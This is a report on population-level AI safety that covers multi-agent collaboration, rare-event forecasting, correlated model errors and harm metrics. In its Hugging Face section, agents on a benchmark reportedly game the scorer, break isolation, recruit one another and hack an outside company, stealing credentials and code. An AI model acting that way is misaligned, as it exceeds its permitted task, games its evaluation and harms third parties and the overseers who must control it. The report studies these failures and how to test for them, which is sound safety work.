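Interaction can also increase what agents can do, as the patchwork hypothesis predicts. Anthropic tested this by giving 45 agents the same instruction to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own machine, and the agents shared a forum and reviewed each other's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were valid and new. Anthropic compared this group with independent agents that each searched an assigned part of the code.

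Using Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws and the independent agents found 21. But the group used 27 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes), and the independent agents used 6.5 million. About half of the flaws the group found were outside the core directories where the independent agents had to look. Within those directories, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in flaws found per token.

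The group's members built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, and only 12 flaws turned up in both searches. Anthropic expects this kind of specialisation to become the better approach in the future. So far, its experiment gives a good reason to use both methods, but only weak evidence that a group is more capable for the same budget.

Searching for flaws may also be a poor test of teamwork, because one agent can miss a flaw without harming the other agents' work. The Cooperative AI Foundation argues that coordination matters more in a real attack, where agents can build on each other's discoveries and act before the defenders respond.

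### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest independent account of how the agents behaved is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research.

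OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent has to exploit a particular flaw in a piece of software. Each agent had its own task, and OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model. Agents that got stuck began looking for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave each other messages.

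By 13 July about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files. They soon developed a division of labour. One agent sent out hundreds of assignments, and some of the recipients passed parts of the work on to others. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances of passing, because the results might help the rest. Others looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer.

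Most of this effort went into fooling the benchmark's automatic scorer. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, mainly because they hoped to find clues there about how the scorer worked. According to OpenAI, they ran code on Hugging Face's production systems, gained access to credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories.

The agents did all of this because they misunderstood how they would be scored. They had already worked out how to produce the correct answers, but they concluded from the published paper on ExploitGym that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. As METR understands it, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have received full marks just by submitting their answers. Instead, they told newcomers about the check as if it were a fact, and the group spent days trying to defeat it.

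The benchmark could not have revealed any of this, because it scores each agent separately on its own task. Someone reading all the scores could tell how many agents had passed, but not that hundreds of them were working together or had attacked another company. Few tests would do better. The Cooperative AI Foundation found only two examples of multi-agent evaluation in developers' system cards, which were some basic capability tests for Claude Opus 5 and Vending Bench Arena.

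OpenAI did have other evidence. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run in which agents were exchanging messages, but staff saw no need to stop the run. After an outage in early July, OpenAI replaced the affected software, which erased the messages. Two days later, agents in a new run were exchanging messages again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

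*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026) separates failures in how agents interact from failures in governance practices. This incident involved both. A better test might have revealed the risk sooner, but staff who had already seen the agents communicating mostly needed a rule requiring them to stop.

METR's account has limits. OpenAI chose the period and agreed on the questions in advance, and the investigators had six days on site. They also had to rely heavily on AI agents to read roughly 1,300 very long records. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and METR can't rule out that they misled its investigators. The number of messages is easier to check than METR's explanation of why agents sent them.

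### Was it the group, or each copy?

If every copy of the model would have attacked Hugging Face by itself, then a good enough test of one copy could have predicted the attack. The incident supports a population-level approach to testing only if interaction made a difference. (Copies that fail separately for the same reason raise a different problem, shared error.)

Plenty of evidence suggests that the agents were already inclined to misbehave. About 95% of those involved ran on a single internal research model, and OpenAI found that cheating had increased during that model's training. In some training tasks, the model had earned a reward for breaking the rules. In May, an agent with an impossible spreadsheet task tried to get onto the internet without help from other agents. During the July tests, two agents independently broke through the same layer of isolation.

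The agents that exchanged messages were also far from a random sample. Tasks that no model had ever solved made up only 22% of ExploitGym but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed. The Cooperative AI Foundation infers that agents were unlikely to find the messages unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

OpenAI has since built an evaluation that measures how often a model compromises outside systems during ExploitGym. The company found that this rate can fall more than a hundredfold when the model runs with the instructions and software of OpenAI's public products. So model-level evaluation can detect at least part of this tendency, and changing one agent's setup can reduce it.

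However, interaction clearly increased what the agents could do. METR concludes that the group reached several milestones that even very long-running agents of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone. Some experiments would have been pointless for a lone agent, since an agent that wrecks its own run can't use what it learns. Agents also shared stolen credentials and working attack methods, so hundreds of them could use a single discovery.

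It is less clear that interaction changed what the agents were willing to do. When one agent found a way into Hugging Face's data, the share of active agents taking part jumped from about 20% to more than 90%. Many recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and joined anyway to help their peers. A reader's comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, the LessWrong version of METR's report, quotes an agent that refused because it judged the activity malicious. But copies of one model may all take the same opportunity without any pressure from each other. The jump shows that information spread quickly, but not how much the agents were influenced by each other's example.

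Researchers could separate these explanations by running the same agents with no contact, then with a file that contained the group's methods but no sign of other agents, and then with live messages. If the agents attacked as often with the file as with the messages, information would be enough to explain the attack. If they attacked much more often with the messages, peers would have changed their behaviour. Outsiders can't currently run this experiment on the main model, because OpenAI has deactivated it and METR never had access.

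The two explanations also overlap, since each copy had learned to look for other agents. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, but it found that in rare cases during training, agents had used improvised channels instead and rewards had reinforced the habit. A tester who examined one copy in an empty environment would never see this, because the copy would have no messages to answer.

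OpenAI attributes the incident to a combination of impossible tasks, agents that persisted for a long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. This explanation fits the evidence well. The tendency to cheat explains why agents went looking for help, and the messages explain how separate attempts to cheat became an organised attack.

The Cooperative AI Foundation expects groups that form like this to become more ambitious. An agent with a bigger goal is less likely to succeed alone, so it has more reason to recruit others, and goals that make agents seek influence may spread further. The foundation admits that the incident gives mixed support for this. The agents recruited each other because they were stuck, but throughout they kept to the modest goal of passing a test.

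### Does safety always erode in closed societies?

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues more generally that a society of agents can't continuously improve itself, remain completely isolated from people and stay safe all at the same time.

They describe the society by *P*, the probability of each text it might produce. A second distribution, *π*\*, gives the probabilities those texts ought to have by human standards, and puts almost all its weight on safe texts. Their measure of danger is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of *P* from *π*\*, which is large when the society rarely produces texts that *π*\* makes likely. The argument goes like this:

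1. In each round the agents produce *N* texts and train on those texts alone.
2. No new information about *π*\* comes in from outside, so the society's information about human standards can't increase.
3. If a kind of text has probability *p*, all *N* samples will lack it with probability (1 − *p*)^*N*. When *p* is 1/*N* and *N* is large, that is about 37%.
4. If neither that kind of text nor anything similar is in the sample, its probability tends to shrink. This is an assumption about how the agents learn.
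5. So a safe kind of text that becomes rare enough tends to disappear, and the society moves away from *π*\*.

The conclusion is weaker than it sounds, because the society's information about human standards can't increase but could stay the same. The theorem also assumes that a safe kind of text is already very rare, and doesn't show that every society will reach that point. Wang and colleagues word the formal result carefully, writing that isolated societies "typically" degrade, but in their abstract they call a safe isolated society impossible.

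The argument also applies to unsafe texts. Suppose the agents reproduce the frequencies in their samples exactly, and nothing filters the samples. If 99% of the texts are safe at the start, the expected share of safe texts is 99% in every later round. Rare kinds of text disappear by chance, including unsafe ones. If the process continues until only one kind is left, there is a 99% chance that it is a safe one.

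To show that safety declines, Wang and colleagues need to explain why unsafe texts would gain at the expense of safe ones. They suggest, by analogy with thermodynamics, that safety takes constant effort to maintain and that agents will drop it to be more efficient. This doesn't follow from the mathematics, though it could be true of some agents.

Their measure also rises when safe texts become less varied, which makes this harder to see. For example, a society that only repeated a single polite refusal would be very far from *π*\*, though it would be more unhelpful than dangerous.

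A fixed safety checker, trained before the society is isolated and never updated, might also avoid the problem. It could keep rejecting unsafe texts without new information, at least until the agents found some it failed to detect. The theory leaves out this possibility because it assumes that every agent retrains in every round.

The evidence from Moltbook, the social network for agents, doesn't fit the theory well. The agents there have human owners who can give them instructions, and posting doesn't retrain the models they run on. Wang and colleagues present selected conversations, such as one in which agents embrace an invented religion called Crustafarianism and another in which some agents add details to a plan to destroy human civilisation. They classify one exchange as a collusion attack, although the agents joked and also advised immediately replacing an exposed password-like key.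 These conversations are good examples of agents going along with each other, but they don't show that the agents became less safe over time.

Wang and colleagues also ran a small experiment with agents based on the model Qwen3-8B. This experiment is closer to the theory because its agents do learn from their own output.

All of the mathematics applies equally well to a single model that trains on its own output, and its developer could look for the decline by testing that model after each round. If the theory is right, the danger it describes comes from self-training, so any model that learns only from itself would share it with a group of agents.

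## Many copies, many users: rare events and shared errors

Populations of copies and of users can be at risk even if their members never affect each other. Most of the researchers cited below study model testing, hiring, finance or mental health and don't call their subject distributional safety, but their results apply to populations like these.

### What a clean test proves

If one query in 10 million does harm and people send a billion queries a day, 100 queries do harm each day. A test of 10,000 typical queries will almost certainly not include a harmful one.

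A test that finds no harm still puts an upper limit on the rate of harm. If that rate is *p*, the probability that 10,000 queries are all harmless is (1 − *p*)^10,000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3 in 10,000. The developer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3 in 10,000. At a billion queries a day, a rate below that limit could still mean almost 300,000 harms daily.

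To lower the limit to one in 10 million, the developer would need to check about 30 million results and find no harm in any of them. Someone would still have to decide separately whether 100 harms a day is acceptable.

### Extrapolating from small tests

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information out of each test query. A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a query that got a harmless answer today might get a harmful one in one attempt out of 10,000. They call this chance the query's elicitation probability. It distinguishes a query that nearly works from one that never will, even if neither has produced any harm yet. Their method works like this:

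1. Draw a test sample, say 1,000 queries, from the same source as the queries expected after release.
2. Estimate the elicitation probability *p* of each query, either from the probability that the model assigns to a particular harmful answer or by sampling many answers.
3. Convert each *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
4. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line between the score and the logarithm of the share of queries that exceed it.
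5. Extend the line to find the score that only one query in *n* should exceed, where *n* is the number of queries after release, and convert it back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums. It implies that every tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −log *p* by the same factor. Suppose, with invented figures, that the riskiest query in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−8, and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 10^−4. The exponent has halved, so the method predicts that it will halve with each further tenfold increase, giving 10^−2 for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 10^−1 for the riskiest in 100,000. A developer who tested 1,000 queries and found none that works more than once in 10,000 attempts should therefore expect 100,000 user queries to include one that works once in ten.

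Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they used 900 queries to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of misuse forecasts were that close. But the average error in the main test was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts must have been much further off. The forecast was too low only 34% of the time, so the method is more likely to overstate the risk than to understate it.

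Their longest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test, because they had to run the larger set to check the forecasts. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion a day is a millionfold increase. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, whereas real attackers change their approach when something fails. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that a forecast can go wrong if people send the released model a rare kind of input that the test set lacks. It proposes training a model so that small samples of its behaviour predict the worst cases in large ones. Such a model wouldn't necessarily fail less often, but its developer would have a better idea of the risk before deciding whether to release it.

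Another difficulty is that directly estimating a one-in-a-million probability can take millions of samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) suggests sampling from a deliberately less safe version of the model, which produces harmful answers more often, and then correcting for the difference. If the less safe version gives a certain answer 1,000 times as often as the original does, each appearance of that answer counts as a thousandth of a case.

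### Replaying real conversations

Users' conversations with a developer's older model are a good source of realistic queries for testing a new one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. An automated grader counted the bad replies to forecast how often the model would produce them after release. Once OpenAI had released the model, the same grader checked real conversations to test the forecast.

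The study covers 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as deceiving the user about tool use, in about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate. Because the conversations were real, the new models suspected a test about as rarely as they did in ordinary use. This reduces the problem of models behaving differently when they recognise an evaluation.

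Across 60 forecasts, predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This overstates the forecasts' accuracy, because some kinds of misbehaviour are far more common than others and any sensible forecast would get that right. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better on average than assuming that each rate would stay the same as the previous model's. It was more useful when rates had changed, beating that assumption for eight of the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

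The least accurate prediction for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", a form of cheating first seen in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later found 35.2. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated tools and the real ones, which engineers may be able to fix.

The rarity of some events is a more basic limit. Williams and colleagues set their threshold for detecting a new kind of misbehaviour at about 3 in 100,000, which is 300 times the rate of the one-in-10-million harm in the example above. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that this kind of simulation loses resolution as events become rarer. Replaying conversations is therefore a good way to estimate the rates of fairly common failures, but estimating the rarest still requires extrapolation.

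### When copies fail together

The earlier example of a thousand copies covered only the two extremes, in which they fail independently or all together. To cover the cases in between, suppose that *N* copies of a model each fail on a given day with probability *p*, and that the correlation between the failures of any two copies is *r*. If *r* is 0, the failures are uncorrelated, as they would be for independent copies, and if *r* is 1, the copies always fail together. The expected number of failures is *Np* in either case, but the variance of the number is

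*Np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*].

Each copy adds *p*(1 − *p*) to the variance, and the correlations between copies add the rest. There are far more pairs than copies, so even a weak correlation can add a lot. With 1,000 copies that each fail on 1% of days, the mean is 10 failures a day whatever *r* is. The standard deviation, which measures how far a typical day is from the mean, is about 3 if *r* is 0, about 10 if *r* is 0.01, and about 32 if *r* is 0.1.

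Adding more copies doesn't remove the effect of correlation. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula for the average per agent, dividing the variance by *N*². One part of the variance then shrinks as *N* grows, but the other part, *rp*(1 − *p*), stays the same. With a million copies and *r* at 0.1, the mean is 10,000 failures a day and the standard deviation is about 31,000, compared with about 100 without correlation.

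The correlation still says little about the worst possible day. Consider two invented patterns for the same 1,000 copies:

- On about 9% of days, something makes every copy fail with a probability of about 11%, independently of the others. On all other days nothing fails.
- On one day in ten, all the copies behave identically, so they either all fail (with a probability of 1%) or all work. On other days they fail independently.

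Both patterns have a mean of 10 failures a day and a correlation of 0.1. Under the first, a bad day has about 110 failures and almost never 200. Under the second, all 1,000 copies fail at once on one day in a thousand. An operator who knew only *p* and *r* couldn't tell which to prepare for.

Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found signs of this problem in real models. All 67 models tested, from 21 providers, failed on the same 5.2% of a set of competition mathematics problems. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlations between pairs of models predicted that they would all fail on only a little over 2%. The 5.2% figure is based on just 17 problems, so the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%. An error in the answer key would also look like a failure by every model.

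### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Chen's result concerns different models. An organisation might use several models in the hope of avoiding correlated failure, but how well this works depends on how often their mistakes coincide.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. In a set of 71 models and four-choice questions, this happened 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if models chose randomly among the wrong answers. In a set of 349 models, where most questions had ten choices, the figures were 42% and 13%. Wrong answers are rarely equally tempting, so some of this agreement could come from wrong options designed to mislead.

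Other studies find the same pattern in very different tasks:

- *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which answered a legal question wrongly chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model was right on 90.5%. Part of that gap may just be weaker models outvoting a better one.
- *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.77, whereas human forecasters typically have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.
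- *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had 15 small models make rough numerical estimates. Their average errors on each question had a correlation of 0.83, or about 0.65 by measures that give less weight to extreme cases.

Whether two models come from the same company seems to have a limited effect on how similar their errors are. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company make somewhat more similar errors, but also that more accurate models err more alike even when they come from different companies. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied models that judge other models' answers. Errors by leading judges from different providers had a correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between Google's Gemini models. The correlation between leading judges and open-weight ones (models that anyone can download) was only 0.07.

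By the variance formula, averaging *N* opinions with correlation *r* is only as useful as averaging *N*/[1 + (*N* − 1)*r*] independent ones. The six leading judges had an average correlation of 0.44, so they were as useful as about 1.9 independent judges.

*Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found the reverse of Kim and colleagues' result. It measured the errors of several models on 62 tasks and found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, the two best performers, compared with an average of 0.90 among the weaker models. The link between accuracy and similarity may therefore depend on the task.

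A more general objection is that errors can coincide simply because some questions are hard. Two students who have never met can both miss the hardest question in an exam without either having copied. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalysed the data that Kim and colleagues had used and allowed for the difficulty of each question. Most of the correlation disappeared, and in some cases it became slightly negative.

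But Jo and colleagues had to estimate the difficulty from the models' own answers, so a blind spot shared by every model would make the questions it affects look hard. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, those models seemed unrelated, which is implausible, and the correlation reappeared as they added models from other companies. They conclude that the data can't yet show which explanation is right.

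Someone planning for simultaneous failures doesn't need to know what causes shared errors, because the failures coincide whatever the cause. But the cause matters a lot when choosing a remedy. Switching providers helps with a blind spot that only one company's models have, but not with a question that is too hard for all of them.

All these studies gave every model the same questions. In ordinary use people ask different things, so failures are probably much less correlated than these figures suggest, unless many models receive the same bad input. Ross and colleagues simulated this in a market where AI models traded alongside random traders. With ordinary commentary, the models kept the price closer to the asset's true value than random traders did alone. When all the models read comments claiming that the stated value was 25% to 30% too high, the average pricing error rose with their share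 of trading, reaching five to seven times the baseline when they did all of it. The models were trading sensibly on what they had read, while the random traders were unaffected by the comments because they didn't read them.

### Spreading the risk across providers

In *Safe Models Do Not Guarantee Safe Societies*, Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) propose that government systems run several models in parallel, flag cases where the models disagree, and allow providers to be replaced without rebuilding the system. They are partly concerned that citizens, journalists and officials who rely on the same few models will come to hold the same opinions for the same bad reasons.

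The proposal combines two kinds of protection. When several models answer the same question, disagreement between them can reveal a mistake, unless they all make it. An organisation that can switch providers can also keep working after one fails, even if the models usually make similar mistakes.

Some evidence suggests that combining models helps. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program reduced the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. It also cites a study in which combining models gave less than half the improvement expected if their errors were independent. It warns that vendors train on overlapping data and sometimes build on the same base models, so buyers should measure how correlated the models' errors are, and do so again after every update. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts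 Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also says that the number of providers may overstate how diverse a system is.

An organisation can also divide its work among models from several providers. If it replaces the 1,000 copies with *p* at 1% and *r* at 0.1 with 250 copies from each of four providers, and models from different providers fail independently, the standard deviation falls from 32 to 16. If the correlation between providers is half as strong as the correlation between copies from the same provider, it falls only to 25.

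The second figure may still be optimistic. In one of Chen's tests, the average correlation was 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.46 between models from different families. But identical copies have more in common than different models from one family, so dividing the work should help more than the difference between those averages implies.

Dividing the work among four providers doesn't reduce the expected number of failures. If the other three providers' models fail 1.5% of the time, the expected number rises from 10 to almost 14 a day. Accepting more failures to make it less likely that all the work fails at once could make sense for a payment system, which can handle a few errors each day but not a total failure. It could be a bad choice for a medical service where every error hurts a different patient.

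In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) question whether it is so bad for everyone to use the same algorithm. They doubt that sharing an algorithm makes the same people more likely to be rejected everywhere, which is a common worry. Kim and colleagues simulated this kind of exclusion with up to 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms had chosen at random, fewer than 1% of applicants would have received no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% received none. But 20 firms with perfect judgment would all interview the same people and reject the other 75%, so the exclusion rate alone can't show how many people the models treated unfairly.

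### Counting signs of harm among users

After release, a company can count how often signs of trouble appear among its users. The first such figures in this table come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), and the others come from Anthropic researchers. In *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Sharma, McCain and colleagues studied 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment", which they define as false beliefs about reality, value judgments that aren't truly the person's own, or actions that conflict with the person's values.

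| Sign | Share | Counted among | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | Users active in a week | OpenAI |
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | Users active in a week | OpenAI |
| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | Users active in a week | OpenAI |
| Severe potential to distort the user's view of reality | 0.076% | Conversations | Sharma and colleagues |
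| Severe vulnerability of the user | About 0.3% | Conversations | Sharma and colleagues |
| Evidence that a distorted belief took hold | 0.048% | Conversations | Sharma and colleagues |
| Evidence that the user acted against their own values | 0.018% | Conversations | Sharma and colleagues |

These small percentages represent a lot of people. The Daily Aus' *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* applied the first two to ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users and got 560,000 and about 1.2 million people. The groups overlap, so adding the numbers would count some people twice. Multiplying them by 52 wouldn't give a yearly figure either, since many of the same people may appear every week.

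The two companies' rates aren't comparable, because OpenAI's main figures count people and Anthropic's count conversations. OpenAI also counted messages, and the share with possible signs of psychosis or mania was 0.01%, a seventh of the share of users. Someone who sends 200 ordinary messages and one alarming one counts as an affected user, even though only one of their 201 messages is counted as alarming.

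Detection errors are a serious problem in counts of something this rare. OpenAI accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases. If its system wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000, it would flag about 400,000 healthy people a week, accounting for most of the 560,000. OpenAI doesn't publish the actual error rate, and warns that its estimates may change substantially as its methods improve.

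Sharma and colleagues used one Claude model to discard irrelevant conversations and another to rate the rest on a four-level scale from "none" to "severe". More than 95% of the ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient test, since a conversation that the human rated "moderate" and the model rated "severe" would pass. Sharma and colleagues consider their figures for actual disempowerment a likely lower bound, because a user who regrets following Claude's advice may never come back to say so.

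The study's overall rate also hides large differences between topics. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, compared with under 1% of those about software, which accounted for about 40% of use. If more people began using Claude for programming, the overall rate would fall without anyone becoming safer. User ratings wouldn't reveal the problem either, because in a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential got more approval than average.

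Newer figures are scarce. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported that more than 900 million people a week used ChatGPT in February 2026. It also announced new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health, but gave no new rates.

### What the rate would be without the AI

These figures don't show that a chatbot caused the harm. Some people would have been in crisis anyway, and may have turned to ChatGPT because of it. OpenAI also trains the model to direct them to crisis lines, so ChatGPT could be helping some of the people included in the figures.

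To measure the effect, researchers need to know how many of the same people would have been in crisis without the chatbot. Even if the 0.15% figure for suicidal planning or intent is exactly right, researchers can't tell from it whether ChatGPT adds cases or prevents them. Among 800 million users, ChatGPT adds 80,000 cases a week if the rate without it would have been 0.14%, and prevents 80,000 if that rate would have been 0.16%.

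Changes over time can also have several explanations. Sharma and colleagues found that moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. The new models might be responsible, but different people may have started leaving feedback, or users may have begun to trust AI with more personal matters. Sharma and colleagues don't attribute the rise to any model.

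A company could separate these explanations by giving a new model to a random half of its users first and comparing the two halves. This would show whether the new model is worse than the old one, but not whether people would be better off with no chatbot. To find that out, researchers would need a comparison group without access and a measure that doesn't depend on chat records, such as hospital admissions.

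## Metrics for expected harm among interacting agents

A company that counts signs of harm among users needs a person or a program to read and judge their conversations. An exchange between two agents can be harder to judge, because its effects may show up later or affect somebody else. SWARM, the simulation framework by Aiersilan and Savitt, therefore computes its measures of harm from soft labels, which estimate how likely each interaction is to be beneficial.

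### From four signals to a probability

The evaluator in SWARM can observe four things about an interaction: how much progress the agents made on the task, how often they had to redo work, how often a verifier rejected the work, and whether engagement rose or fell. SWARM turns each of these into a number and combines them into a score *v* between −1 and 1. Task progress has a weight of 0.4, and each of the other signals has a weight of 0.2. The soft label is then

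*p* = 1/(1 + exp(−*kv*)),

where *k* sets how steeply the probability rises with the score. Aiersilan and Savitt use *k* = 2.

Suppose two agents get 0.5 for task progress, +1 for no rework, +1 for no rejections and 0 for unchanged engagement. The score is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.6, so *p* is about 0.77.

SWARM also assigns a value to the interaction. With the baseline payoffs, a beneficial interaction gives the two agents a combined gain of 2 units, and a harmful one gives them a combined loss of 1 unit and everyone else a loss of 2. The pair's expected surplus is 2*p* − (1 − *p*), or about 1.31, and the expected externality is 2(1 − *p*), or about 0.46. The surplus exceeds the externality by about 0.84, so the interaction is worth having.

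The pair can expect to gain whenever *p* is above 1/3, but their gain exceeds the harm to others only when *p* is above 0.6. Agents that care only about their own payoffs will therefore accept interactions with *p* between 1/3 and 0.6.

A setting called *ρ* (rho) sets the share of the expected externality that each agent bears. It also affects the welfare SWARM reports, which is calculated from the agents' payoffs and so leaves out any harm they don't bear. The SWARM project page describes a "purity paradox", in which populations with only 20% honest agents had 55% higher welfare than entirely honest ones. It calls this a measurement artefact and reports that the effect disappears once *ρ* reaches 0.5. The payoff equations suggest that this is because each interaction has two parties. Their combined payoffs count all of the expected harm when *ρ* is 0.5, only part of it when *ρ* is lower,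 and double the harm when *ρ* is 1.

### Which interactions the agents let in

The toxicity rate is the average of 1 − *p* over accepted interactions. The quality gap is the average *p* of accepted interactions minus the average *p* of rejected ones. Here is a small invented market:

| Score *v* | Soft label *p* | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.83 | Accepted |
| 0.6 | 0.77 | Accepted |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | Accepted |
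| −0.2 | 0.40 | Accepted |
| 0.4 | 0.69 | Rejected |
| −0.6 | 0.23 | Rejected |

The accepted interactions have an average label of 0.65, so the toxicity rate is 0.35. The rejected interactions average 0.46, so the quality gap is 0.19. The agents made one obvious mistake by accepting the interaction at 0.40 and rejecting the one at 0.69, but on average they accepted better interactions than they rejected.

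If they had instead rejected the best interaction and accepted the worst from the same set of offers, the toxicity rate would be 0.50 and the quality gap about −0.26.

A population can score well on one measure and badly on the other. If all the options are poor, agents that choose well will have a positive quality gap but also a high toxicity rate. A slightly negative gap does little damage when all the options are excellent.

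A third measure, conditional loss, is like the quality gap but compares payoffs instead of quality. It is the average payoff of accepted interactions minus the average payoff of all interactions. Despite the name, a negative value is bad, because it means that agents' choices are destroying value.

The quality gap is based on an idea from George Akerlof's 1970 paper on the market for "lemons", or bad used cars. Suppose good cars are worth $10,000 to buyers, lemons are worth $4,000, and half the cars are lemons. Buyers who can't tell them apart will offer about $7,000. If owners of good cars want at least $8,000, they will withdraw, leaving only lemons. Economists call this adverse selection, and a negative quality gap is a sign of it.

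Aiersilan and Savitt report something similar with a real language model. In markets that included deceptive agents, GPT-4o Mini turned down about 73 of 80 opportunities to trade. Akerlof's theory predicts this behaviour, but a model that is wary of every offer would behave the same way. Comparing these results with a market of honest agents would help distinguish the two explanations.

The documentation for SWARM also cites work on financial markets, including a 1985 model by Glosten and Milgrom. In their model, a dealer trades with people who may know more about a share than the dealer does. The dealer's selling price is the expected value of the share given that somebody wants to buy it, and the buying price is the expected value given that somebody wants to sell. The difference is the bid-ask spread, which exists even if trading costs nothing, because a customer's wish to trade is information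 about the share's value. The quality gap is likewise a difference between two averages, each conditional on what somebody decided, so it measures how much information about quality those decisions contain.

The quality gap is informative only if agents decide what to accept on some basis other than the soft label. If they accept everything above a fixed *p*, the gap is positive by construction.

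### Replaying the same decision

SWARM can replay the same decision many times to see whether agents choose consistently. Its incoherence index is the variance of the decision across these replays divided by the expected error. This closely resembles a measure in *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema et al., 2026). That paper splits a model's error into bias (repeating the same mistake) and variance (choosing differently each time), and defines incoherence as the share of error that comes from variance.

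An agent that rarely errs can have a high index, which the project page describes as a sign of unstable decisions. If an agent should reject a harmful offer but accepts it in a fraction *q* of replays, the variance of its decision is *q*(1 − *q*) and its expected error is *q*, so the index, their ratio, is 1 − *q*. An agent that always accepts the offer scores 0, and one that accepts it 1% of the time scores 0.99. Hägele and colleagues point out that a model can make fewer errors overall and still be more incoherent. Anyone who uses the index therefore needs to report the error rate with it.

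For a population of copies, a low value may be more worrying than a high one. If a model makes the same mistake in every replay, its copies will probably all make it too, whereas comparing the copies' answers might reveal a mistake that varies.

Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question. Variance accounted for a larger share of the models' error when they reasoned longer or took more actions. Larger models in the Qwen3 family became more consistent on easy questions but not on the hardest ones. If newer models follow the same pattern, inconsistency will account for a larger share of failures as agents take on longer tasks.

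The documentation adds a measure called illusion delta, meant to detect systems that look better than they are:

illusion delta = *C*(perceived) − *C*(distributed).

*C*(perceived) is the average soft label of accepted interactions, and *C*(distributed) is 1 minus the average disagreement between replays. According to the documentation, a high value means "fluent but fragile" and a low one means genuine stability.

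The algebra doesn't support the second reading. *C*(perceived) equals 1 minus the toxicity rate, so the formula reduces to disagreement minus toxicity. If two systems' replays both disagree 30% of the time, but one has a toxicity rate of 0.2 and the other 0.6, their illusion deltas are 0.1 and −0.3. The second system is just as unstable and much more harmful, but its lower illusion delta would make it look more stable. It is better to look at disagreement and toxicity separately.

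### The case against pass or fail

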